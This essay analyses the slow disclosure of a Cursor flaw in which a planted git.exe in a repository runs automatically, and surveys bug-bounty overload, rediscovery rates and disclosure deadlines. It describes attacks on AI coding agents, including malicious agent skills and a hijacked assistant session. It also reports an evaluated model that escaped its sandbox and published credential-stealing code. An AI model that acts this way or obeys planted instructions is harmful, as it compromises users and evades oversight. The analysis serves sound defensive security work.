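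Finders who disagree with a verdict can also appeal through the CVE programme, though that is slow. In February 2026, someone who had reported a bug to curl asked MITRE to overrule the project's decision that it was not a vulnerability. MITRE asked curl for its reasoning three times and decided in curl's favour on 24 June, 134 days after curl first heard of the dispute. A successful appeal would have produced only a CVE number, and curl had already fixed the bug.

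### The git.exe report, date by date

Mindgard published this timeline with the details of the flaw. The second column counts the days since its first email.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | 0 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 18 December | 3 | Mindgard asks whether the report has arrived |
| 13 January 2026 | 29 | Mindgard asks for a contact on LinkedIn, and somebody mentions Cursor's CISO in the comments |
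| 15 January | 31 | The CISO explains that an automatic invitation to the private HackerOne programme failed, and sends one by hand. Mindgard submits the report again |
| 16 January | 32 | The programme closes the report as Informative and out of scope. Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| 20 January | 36 | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has received the report |
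| 16 February | 63 | Mindgard asks for an update and gets no reply |
| 3 March | 78 | Mindgard asks again and gets no reply |
| 17 March | 92 | Mindgard writes directly to the CISO |
| 18 March | 93 | HackerOne says that it has contacted Cursor |
| 1 April | 107 | Mindgard asks again, and HackerOne confirms that it has no update from Cursor |
| 1 June | 168 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
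| 3 June | 170 | HackerOne gives guidance on disclosure |
| 14 July | 211 | Mindgard publishes the details |

Mindgard says Cursor released more than 197 versions in this time, but elsewhere in the same article says "more than 70", without explaining the difference. Even at the lower number, Cursor released a version about every three days.

The first handover, from Cursor's mailbox to HackerOne, failed because software did not send an invitation. Cursor could have caught this by comparing the messages in its security mailbox with the invitations it had sent. Mindgard could also have seen a sign of the failure on 22 December, when five business days from the first email ended, but its next recorded attempt to reach Cursor came three weeks later. Christmas may explain some of the gap.

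The second failure came at triage. The report was closed within a day, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw only after Mindgard objected. The demonstration takes minutes, so requiring triagers to try it before closing a report would have added little work. Reproducing the flaw confirmed that it was real, but didn't settle whether Cursor considered it in scope. HackerOne forwarded the report, and Mindgard never received a decision on scope through the programme.

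Cursor received the details in the handover, but Mindgard didn't get the name of someone responsible for the report or a date for the next reply. With those, a missed date in early February would have revealed the problem. Instead, Mindgard had to work out from three unanswered requests that nobody was going to respond. HackerOne could also see that Cursor wasn't replying and contacted it in March, but a platform can't make its customer answer. Early March, after the second unanswered request, would have been a sensible time to bring in a coordinator, but no coordinator appears in the timeline.

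The warning before publication may also not have reached Cursor. Mindgard recorded that it told HackerOne on 1 June, but its timeline doesn't mention a message to Cursor or show whether HackerOne passed the warning on. A dated email to Cursor's CISO would have settled whether Cursor knew about the planned publication.

### Scope, handovers, ownership and growth

Scope rules have the most direct evidence behind them. The programme closed the report as out of scope in January, and Cursor gave the same reason in July. Cursor also closed the Manifold and Lumia reports partly or wholly on similar grounds. GitHub's written rule is that "Cloning is an act of trust", so harm from a repository the user cloned is generally the user's responsibility. Its examples include Git hooks that run in a repository and prompt injection through content the user gave to an AI tool. Read literally, the rule would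 exclude a planted git.exe and most attacks that a developer's own agent carries out. But GitHub paid Kalendarov and colleagues for their Copilot CLI report, so either it makes exceptions or the rule came later.

GitHub still wants reports of ways to bypass its actual security controls. This rule favours products that have few controls. Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust off by default, so a planted git.exe had no trust prompt to bypass. If the prompt had been on by default and the file had run before the prompt appeared, the same behaviour would have been much easier to report as a vulnerability.

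A scope rule can't explain the whole delay, however, because Cursor fixed Manifold's finding even though it decided the report didn't qualify. If anyone decided to fix the git.exe flaw before Mindgard published, the decision had no visible effect.

Failed handovers almost certainly explain the first 31 days, because Cursor's CISO said so at the time. They explain the 175 days between delivery and publication less well. In July, Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner", but it did not say when it had ruled the report out of scope. If it decided in January or February, the report was never waiting for an engineer, and Cursor's main communication failure was not telling Mindgard. But if it decided in July, the report may have sat unread for months. These problems would need different fixes, and Cursor could settle which one occurred by publishing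 the date of its decision.

In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, points to a structural reason why reports get lost between organisations. Microsoft receives, checks and pays for reports and fixes the flaws itself, he writes, whereas a platform sorts reports for its customers. Ellis doesn't discuss Cursor, but the timeline of its case fits his explanation. HackerOne knew that the flaw was real and only Cursor could fix it, so each could regard its own part as done.

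Little evidence supports the idea that nobody at Cursor felt responsible for the code because the editor began as a copy of VS Code. If Mindgard's founder is right that Cursor introduced the behaviour after the split from VS Code, the code was Cursor's own. A company can also lose track of who maintains its own code, but no one has published evidence that this happened at Cursor.

Mindgard suggested that Cursor left the flaw open because it put growth ahead of its users' safety. The company was certainly growing. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in June 2026, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, and Mindgard puts the number of active users at more than seven million. The June sale doesn't explain the delay well because Cursor had held the report since January, although negotiations might have distracted managers before then. Cursor's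 frequent releases are better evidence for Mindgard's view, since they show that it could have delivered a small fix to users on almost any day. They don't explain why it didn't, and companies that aren't growing also leave flaws open.

### How many reports are arriving

Mindgard also asked whether increasingly capable AI models had overloaded bounty programmes. Many programmes are overloaded, and curl's experience shows two ways this can happen.

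At first, curl received too many bad reports. Its bounty, which began in 2019, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that more than 15% of submissions used to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, and many of the rest were invented or misled by AI. According to LWN, he tried a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, who could open new accounts, and public shaming, which helped a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the flood of bad reports subsided.

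From about March, the project had too many good reports. Submissions soon arrived at more than one a day, double the rate of 2025, although the project offered no money for them. They were more detailed and of higher quality than ever, so each took work to assess. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July to rest, and made the less serious flaws public in October because they were still overwhelmed. Removing the bounty had deterred people who sent made-up reports for money, but it didn't stop people with capable tools from finding and reporting real bugs.

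curl may not be typical. HackerOne compared it with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those for Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose. That comparison covers the year before curl ended its bounty, and the wider figures have since climbed steeply:

- HackerOne reported in spring 2026 that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. About 25% described flaws that its staff confirmed as exploitable, and that share had held steady.
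- In the third quarter, volume was 22% higher than in the second and 130% higher than a year before, according to HackerOne figures in CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026).
- The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, as it says in Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*.
- Microsoft's queue grew tenfold to about 10,000 reports a month, according to a conference talk that Ellis attended. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%.

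Even at 24%, Microsoft gets about 2,400 reports a month that lead nowhere. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports take up about 15 people full-time. Ellis explains that obvious junk is quick to close, and that the time goes into plausible reports that turn out to be wrong. Platforms designed their queues never to dismiss a real flaw, so a skilled person has to review every plausible report.

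Platforms have also become faster. Reports rose by 130%, to 2.3 times the earlier number, and HackerOne triaged about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. It hired more triagers and began closing clear duplicates and spam automatically. On these numbers, the platform roughly kept pace, and reports now wait with vendors instead. HackerOne (2026) reports that companies resolve critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, but that their backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%. HackerOne sells services for managing such backlogs, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but curl and Microsoft describe a similar trend.

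GitHub responded in July by splitting its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Elastic built an AI agent that sorts a report for about $2 and matches human triagers' decisions 85% of the time. At Elastic's volume, the agent's decisions would differ from the triagers' on about 200 reports in half a year. Some of those may be human mistakes, but a sorter trained on past human decisions could also learn to reject every report that begins with a malicious repository.

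### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has the largest public record of such a backlog. Its Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists many of them in a public ledger. By May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026).

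By 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck broke these down:

| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
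| Withdrawn | 419 |

About 4% of the listed flaws were marked as fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings, but only 15 more had been marked as fixed, as Garrity shows in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The need for human review slows both the people reporting flaws and the maintainers receiving the reports. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and launched a scanner that lets projects examine the findings themselves. That moves some of the checking to volunteers. curl received 45 reports and had reviewed 34 by early November. Of those, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity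 and was undecided on nine.

The ledger probably makes the shortage of fixes look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly, the ledger won't show it. The number of open entries also doesn't measure danger, since some are unchecked and many may be minor. Still, a gap of several thousand is too big for late updates to explain.

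### Did overload delay the git.exe fix?

Overload explains the general situation in 2026 much better than it explains the handling of this report. HackerOne received the report, closed it, reopened it, reproduced the flaw and delivered the details within five days, so its queue didn't cause the delay. A broken automation had caused the month's delay before that. Mindgard mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model as a possible source of overload, but Cursor had already left several requests unanswered by the time Anthropic launched Glasswing in April.

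Cursor was also dealing with other reports, so its team had time to handle at least some. It fixed Novee's Git-hooks flaw, which also starts with a hostile repository. MITRE's CVE record, *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), appeared on 13 February, three days before Mindgard asked for its first update. The Hacker News counted 33 security advisories that Cursor had published by mid-July, including two on the day Mindgard went public.

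This doesn't completely rule out overload. Cursor hasn't said how many reports it receives, and a busy team might well prioritize a flaw that breaks a protection it advertises, such as the sandbox, over one that its triage has already labelled out of scope. In that case, overload would have made the scope rule matter more, because nobody would have had time to consider whether applying the rule made sense.

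But an overloaded team can still recognise an urgent report. On 15 September 2026, during the worst year for reports in curl's history, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw to the project that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. The report was clear and included a complete, working reproduction, and the people who read it could fix the flaw themselves. The flaw Mindgard reported was just as easy to reproduce, but its report went to a triager who could not change Cursor's code.

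## Estimating how soon attackers will find and use the flaw

The danger an unfixed flaw poses to users depends on how likely someone else is to find it, how long they would need to build a working attack, and whether attackers already reach victims by the same route. Anyone who knew about the git.exe flaw could use it almost at once, and criminals were already sending malicious repositories to developers. It is much harder to estimate the chance that an attacker knew about the flaw during the 211 days between Mindgard's first email and its publication of the details.

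### How often a second person finds the same flaw

Security researchers use the term rediscovery for when someone independently finds a flaw that others already know about, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the US research organisation RAND, analysed 207 exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon used the group as a stand-in for a government's hacking team. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

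*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted cases in which different people reported the same flaw to a vendor. The abstract of its first version, in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged that the count was wrong. Google's automated testing system had filed many of the duplicates in the data on its Chrome browser, and others were repeat reports from one person. The corrected version found duplicates for 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The true rate may be higher, because some projects keep poor records. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, credits only one finder for its 2014 Heartbleed flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other.

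To apply a yearly rate to a different period, suppose that the risk is the same every day. If *r* is the chance of rediscovery within a year, a flaw has a chance of 1 − *r* of getting through the year without a second finder. Its chance of getting through *t* days is (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365), so the chance of rediscovery in that time is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365)

The 211 days before Mindgard published the git.exe flaw are 0.578 of a year. At RAND's rate, the chance that nobody else found the flaw in that time is 0.943^0.578, or 0.967, which leaves a 3.3% chance that someone did.

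| Yearly rate | Origin of the rate | 30 days | 90 days | 211 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 1.1% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 20% | Top of their first estimate | 1.8% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| 50% | Assumed, for comparison | 5.5% | 15.7% | 33.0% |

The assumption of a steady risk fits the data badly. For Android, Herr and colleagues found that 13.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month, whereas the formula predicts 2%. By six months the share was 21.6%, while the formula gives 13% for 211 days. If the git.exe flaw followed the same pattern, most of the chance of a second finder fell in the first month, while Mindgard was still trying to get an answer from Cursor.

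Part of this early peak may come from how the researchers gathered the data. People mostly stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, so there was little time for late duplicate reports of flaws that were fixed quickly. Cursor left the git.exe flaw unfixed for months, which gave other people longer to find it.

RAND's data also support a higher figure than 3.3%. In Ablon's survival analysis of the same collection, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, which works out to about 10% over 211 days. The 5.7% is a median over many one-year windows, which may explain some of the difference.

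Neither study measured how often attackers find a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's data set was small and possibly unusual, and that it showed only how often flaws became public. Attackers have good reason to keep quiet about the flaws they find, so public data can miss those finds, but many second finders are researchers who mean no harm. The formula also leaves out leaks, which could have come from HackerOne or Cursor, since both had the details of the git.exe flaw by late January.

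### Why the old rates are probably too low

About half of the flaws in RAND's collection involved memory corruption, which usually takes skill to find and exploit, but a flaw that runs a planted git.exe takes very little. The same weakness in another Git program had been public since 2020, and anyone who knew about it could test a new tool for it in minutes.

At least one other team was looking for flaws like this in the same winter. Kalendarov and colleagues reported the git.exe weakness in Gemini CLI in early January 2026, three weeks after Mindgard found it in Cursor. On 10 February, 57 days after Mindgard's discovery, they reported that Cursor's command-line tool ran a planted npx.exe. This was a different flaw in a different Cursor product, but someone who has found one can easily look for the other. However, the team had also examined the file-writing tool in Cursor's editor, and their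 article doesn't mention a git.exe flaw there, so they may have missed it even though they knew the pattern.

Several researchers are known to have found the Git configuration weakness behind GitSpawn. When Steven reported it to Git's security team in 2022, he learned that two researchers at SonarSource had independently submitted similar work. The company, now called Sonar, described how the weakness affects Claude Code in April 2026. By May, Cobalt, a security-testing company, had published a white paper explaining how developers can check for the setting. Manifold published GitSpawn in September, and The Hacker News reported that OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups for its three Codex records. Each record covers a different Git setting, so the groups may have found related flaws rather than the same one.

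A list of flaws that more than one person found can mislead, because nobody draws attention to the flaws that only one person found. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, is a better test because its organisers publish the result of every attempt. Contestants have to make their attack work on stage within a time limit, and the organisers check whether anyone already knew about the bugs. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the results from the first day of the May contest, and two other reports by Childs cover the remaining two days. The attempts on AI coding tools went as follows.

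| Target | Worked, with new bugs | Worked, with a known bug | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Half of the ten working attacks relied on a bug that someone else already knew. In the contest's other categories, 26 attacks worked and only five overlapped with a known bug, three of them partly. These numbers are small, and a contest makes many people study the same products at the same time, so they can't be converted into a yearly rate. The difference still suggests that independent researchers find the same bugs more often in coding tools than in operating systems or servers. One of the Codex flaws reported in September had also been a contest entry, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

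The contest also ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years and closed registration on 7 May, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). Some of the people it turned away may have had working attacks too.

AI is a likely reason for the overlap. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes conversations with contestants, all of whom said they had used a language model at some point. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, and all complained of false alarms. Different teams found similar bugs in Codex, and the same was true of Claude Code.

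The maintainers of Linux have seen the same thing on a larger scale. In the kernel documentation, they now tell people to treat any bug found with AI help as already public, because several researchers tend to report such a bug at about the same time, "often on the same day". In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, blames the duplicate reports on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

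If two people give the same model the same code, their discoveries are no longer independent, and rediscovery rates from 2017 are a poor guide. For an easy flaw in a popular coding tool in 2026, the chance that someone else finds it within a year is probably well above 20%, though nobody has measured it. If that chance were 50%, the chance that someone else found the git.exe flaw within 211 days would be one in three.

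### How long it takes to build an attack

In RAND's collection, developers built more than 70% of the exploits within 31 days. A vendor that fixes a difficult flaw in a few weeks may therefore finish before a second finder has a working attack. The git.exe flaw would not have caused this delay, because an attacker could build the exploit by renaming a program. The attacker would still have needed time to create a believable project and persuade a developer who uses Cursor on Windows to open it.

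An attacker may not have to discover a new flaw, because an old one can return. In version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the trust prompt. Sonar published an account of that flaw in April 2026. According to The Hacker News, Manifold found the same start-up behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June. Anyone who had read Sonar's article could have tried the old attack on each new release and noticed when it started working again.

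A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the last vulnerable version with the repaired one to see what changed, then attack users who haven't updated. AI agents probably make this quicker. Trend Micro's researcher found that a coding agent could read large amounts of code much faster than a person, including code in unfamiliar programming languages. The researcher got very close to working exploits before the agent flagged the conversation as a possible policy violation. This was an informal trial of finding bugs and didn't measure how well agents work backwards from patches, but that should be easier because a patch shows where to look.

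### Attackers with AI agents

For most of 2026, AI's effect was clearer in the number of flaws found than in the number of attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to increase, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

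On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). But three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

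The NCSC's two November statements can both be true, because victims take time to report incidents, and attacks can rise markedly even if the number of known flaws grows much faster.

The later statement also says that the attackers use agent software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. The statement doesn't mention repositories or coding tools. But if attackers' agents mostly apply known techniques faster, a flaw becomes more useful to them once its details are public, and the git.exe flaw can be described in one sentence.

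Trent describes an accident that shows how quickly an agent can reach real victims. In a security evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the isolation failed, which gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet. The model treated the environment as a simulation, wrote a Python package that stole credentials, and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner.

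Most flaws never lead to an attack, however. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The 2026 total had passed 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, so about 1,400 would have been exploited. That total was more than double the 2025 figure, while the share exploited stayed about the same, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

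The 1.4% is an average over all kinds of software and is probably too low for the git.exe flaw. An attacker needed almost no skill, the product had millions of users, and the details were public for weeks before Cursor released a fix. The main factor lowering the risk is that each victim has to open a malicious project, so an attacker can't simply scan the internet for vulnerable machines.

### Attacks that already reach developers

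Criminals already have a way to get developers to open malicious projects. In fake recruitment campaigns that Jamf Threat Labs linked to North Korea, attackers hid automatic tasks in coding assignments for job candidates. Applicants have a strong reason to open the project and may be afraid to ask questions about it.

These attackers could have used the git.exe flaw by adding one file to the assignment, and victims on Cursor's default settings would have seen no trust prompt. GitSpawn suits the same trick because a recruiter can easily send a zip archive. Attackers have also had a reason to look for alternatives since February, when VS Code turned automatic tasks off by default. But they have little need for an unpatched flaw as long as enough candidates click "trust". That may be the best explanation for why nobody has seen one used in these campaigns.

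Other attackers use the configuration of AI coding tools to stay on a machine they have already infected. Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that began spreading through packages of reusable code in 2025. According to Trent, some versions add a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings or a task to VS Code's, so the malware runs again when the developer starts a session or opens a folder. Removing the infected package doesn't remove the hook or the task, because they are stored elsewhere.

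In September 2026, the security firm Mandiant reported an attack on a software company in which someone hijacked an active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious Python package, which stole access tokens and source code once installed. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. It also infected a package the company published, which led to a second infection.

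This matters when estimating how easily attackers can reach victims. A warning about strangers' repositories would not have protected the company's developers, because the infected projects were their own. If a worm of this kind added a git.exe to every repository it could write to, it would reach people who never open unfamiliar code.

Attackers have also spread malware through the skills that users install for their agents. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, they placed large numbers of malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills contained instructions for agents to download a program that stole browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A separate analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed that 157 were malicious, and a single attacker was responsible for more than half of them. The success of such campaigns depends heavily on a few determined groups, so past averages may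 be of little use for predicting next month's attacks.

### Has anyone used the git.exe flaw or GitSpawn?

There is no public report of an attack using either flaw. For the git.exe flaw, the evidence on attacks is rather old. CISA's assessment in VulnCheck's record, dated 17 July 2026, lists a demonstration but no attacks, and it was made only three days after the details came out.

For GitSpawn, the trackers mainly cover Codex. OpenCVE, a website that tracks CVE records, shows that the core.fsmonitor flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It also lists the flaw's EPSS score, an automated forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, as less than 1%. On 1 December, OffSeq listed no reports of attacks on the related core.hooksPath flaw, and its own sensors had recorded none. OffSeq warns that a lack of evidence of attacks does not indicate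 safety.

That warning is especially relevant here because sensors of this kind usually detect attacks made on them over the internet, and a malicious repository never contacts them. A victim's process log would show Cursor starting git.exe, which looks normal unless someone checks which folder the program came from. Even if a company noticed the theft, its investigators might blame a bad package or a stolen password, particularly before July, because hardly anyone knew about the flaw then.

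The lack of reported attacks since July is somewhat stronger evidence that attackers haven't used the flaw, because security teams now know what to look for and can easily search for a git.exe at the top level of a public repository. But an attacker who sent the project privately, or deleted it afterwards, would leave much less to find.

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none happened if such attacks usually become public. Suppose there was a 5% chance that someone used the git.exe flaw in an attack. If 90% of such attacks would have become public, the lack of reports lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If only 30% would have, the chance falls only to about 3.6%. The lower detection rate seems more realistic for attacks that use private archives sent to individual developers.

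## Deciding when to publish

Mindgard kept the git.exe flaw private for 211 days and then published everything, before Cursor had a fix. A finder in this position can:

- wait for the vendor's fix, however long it takes
- set a deadline, and publish when it passes even if there is no fix
- announce that a flaw exists but keep the details private
- publish all the details immediately

Finders often combine these approaches. Mindgard first waited, then turned to full disclosure. Its timeline shows no deadline before 1 June, when it told HackerOne that it intended to publish.

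For more than ten years, members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, so the team now tells each vendor in its first report when it will publish (Project Zero, 2019).

### Deadlines in force

According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator CERT/CC publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, though it may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC thinks that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. In its advice to finders, it counts the 45 days from its own first attempt to reach the vendor, so the period doesn't begin when a finder emails only the vendor.

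From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. If no patch came, it published on day 90. The team dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over whether each one counts as fixed. It will now publish after a set number of days, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will reduce that number in stages from 90 to 30.

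Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for the flaws that its models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that this is no longer likely because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing full technical details. For a flaw as simple as the git.exe one, Project Zero has the better argument, because anyone who compared the old and new versions would soon see what had changed. A delay is more useful when the patch is hard to interpret and users are slow to install it.

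OpenAI has no fixed deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, with exceptions that include active attacks and vendors that don't respond or are unlikely to act. The exception for unresponsive vendors would have allowed publication of the git.exe flaw after a few months of silence. But without a deadline, a vendor has no date to plan for and less reason to hurry. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, longer than Anthropic does, though VulnCheck may give its customers the details sooner.

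| Finder or coordinator | Normal limit | If attackers already use the flaw | After a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | No set delay |
| Project Zero, before 13 November 2026 | 90 days, or 104 if a fix was on its way | 7 days, or 10 if a fix was on its way | Details 30 days later |
| Project Zero's new policy, from Silvanovich | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Google's company-wide policy applies | No extra delay |
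| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | Full details 45 days later |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | Full details 30 days later |
| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | Usually with consent |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | No separate limit in its stated deadline | No set delay |

Google's reason for the seven-day limit is that each extra day of secrecy lets attackers compromise more devices and accounts. The limit would not have applied to the git.exe flaw, since nobody has reported an attack that used it.

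Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds that a vendor making progress can ask for 14 more days and Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. A maintainer who disputes a "high" rating can therefore gain 15 days. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets dates, reasoning that it affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw.

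Anthropic's policy also seems to contradict itself. Anthropic promises to share details when a patch comes out or the deadline passes, whichever is first, but also says it waits 30 days after a patch before sharing full details. Both statements can be true if Anthropic publishes a short notice first and the technical account later, but Anthropic doesn't explain this in the policy. In June, VulnCheck complained of contradictions in the previous version.

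A deadline has little effect if the finder doesn't enforce it. By June, VulnCheck had counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed after their 90-day deadlines passed, and another 168 were due within a month. In November, Anthropic gave the maintainers of overdue high- and critical-severity flaws 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. Zorz also notes that the new policy excludes findings that no human has reviewed and doesn't specify a deadline for them.

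Anthropic may have hesitated because so many of the flaws had no known patch. On 2 November, it counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. That is more than the 217 fixes in its ledger, but leaves about 4,460 flaws without a known patch. If Anthropic published all of those on time, attackers would learn of thousands of unfixed flaws, many in software that volunteers maintain.

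### Can vendors meet a 30-day deadline?

Many vendors would miss the 90-day deadline at their current speed. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker, lists the team's reports and how long each took to resolve. By 3 November 2026, the 90 days had run out for 46 of the reports the team had filed that year.

| Resolved within | Reports | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 33% |
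| 60 days | 21 | 46% |
| 90 days | 37 | 80% |

Three more took between 94 and 101 days, and six still had no fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. On these figures, more than half of the flaws would have become public without a fix under a 60-day limit, and about two thirds under a 30-day limit.

But vendors work to the deadline they have. Sixteen of the 37 on-time repairs came in the last 30 days of the 90-day deadline, and some of those teams could presumably have finished sooner. According to Silvanovich, vendors gave Project Zero two other reasons to move slowly: they might fix its bugs ahead of more serious ones that had no deadline, or they might stop trying if they saw no chance of finishing in time.

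The time needed for a fix also depends on the type of product. The maintainers of FreeType, a library that draws fonts, resolved each of four reports within four days, while several reports about phone and graphics chips took more than 80 days. An AI coding tool is much closer to FreeType. Cursor released a new version at least every three days while Mindgard was waiting, and the fix was to make the tool look for Git in a trusted place. Thirty days should have been ample once somebody at Cursor had decided to make the fix.

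### The git.exe flaw under each deadline

The table shows when each policy's time limit would have ended, counting from Mindgard's first email on 15 December 2025. Mindgard was not bound by any of these policies.

| Limit | End date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 January 2026 | Cursor had not replied; its CISO did so the next day |
| 45 days | 29 January | HackerOne had confirmed nine days earlier that Cursor had the details |
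| 60 days | 13 February | Cursor published its advisory on Novee's Git-hooks flaw that day |
| 90 days | 15 March | Cursor had left two requests for an update unanswered |
| 120 days | 14 April | HackerOne had confirmed on 1 April that it had no news from Cursor |
| No limit | 14 July (actual publication, day 211) | Cursor had given no decision and no date |

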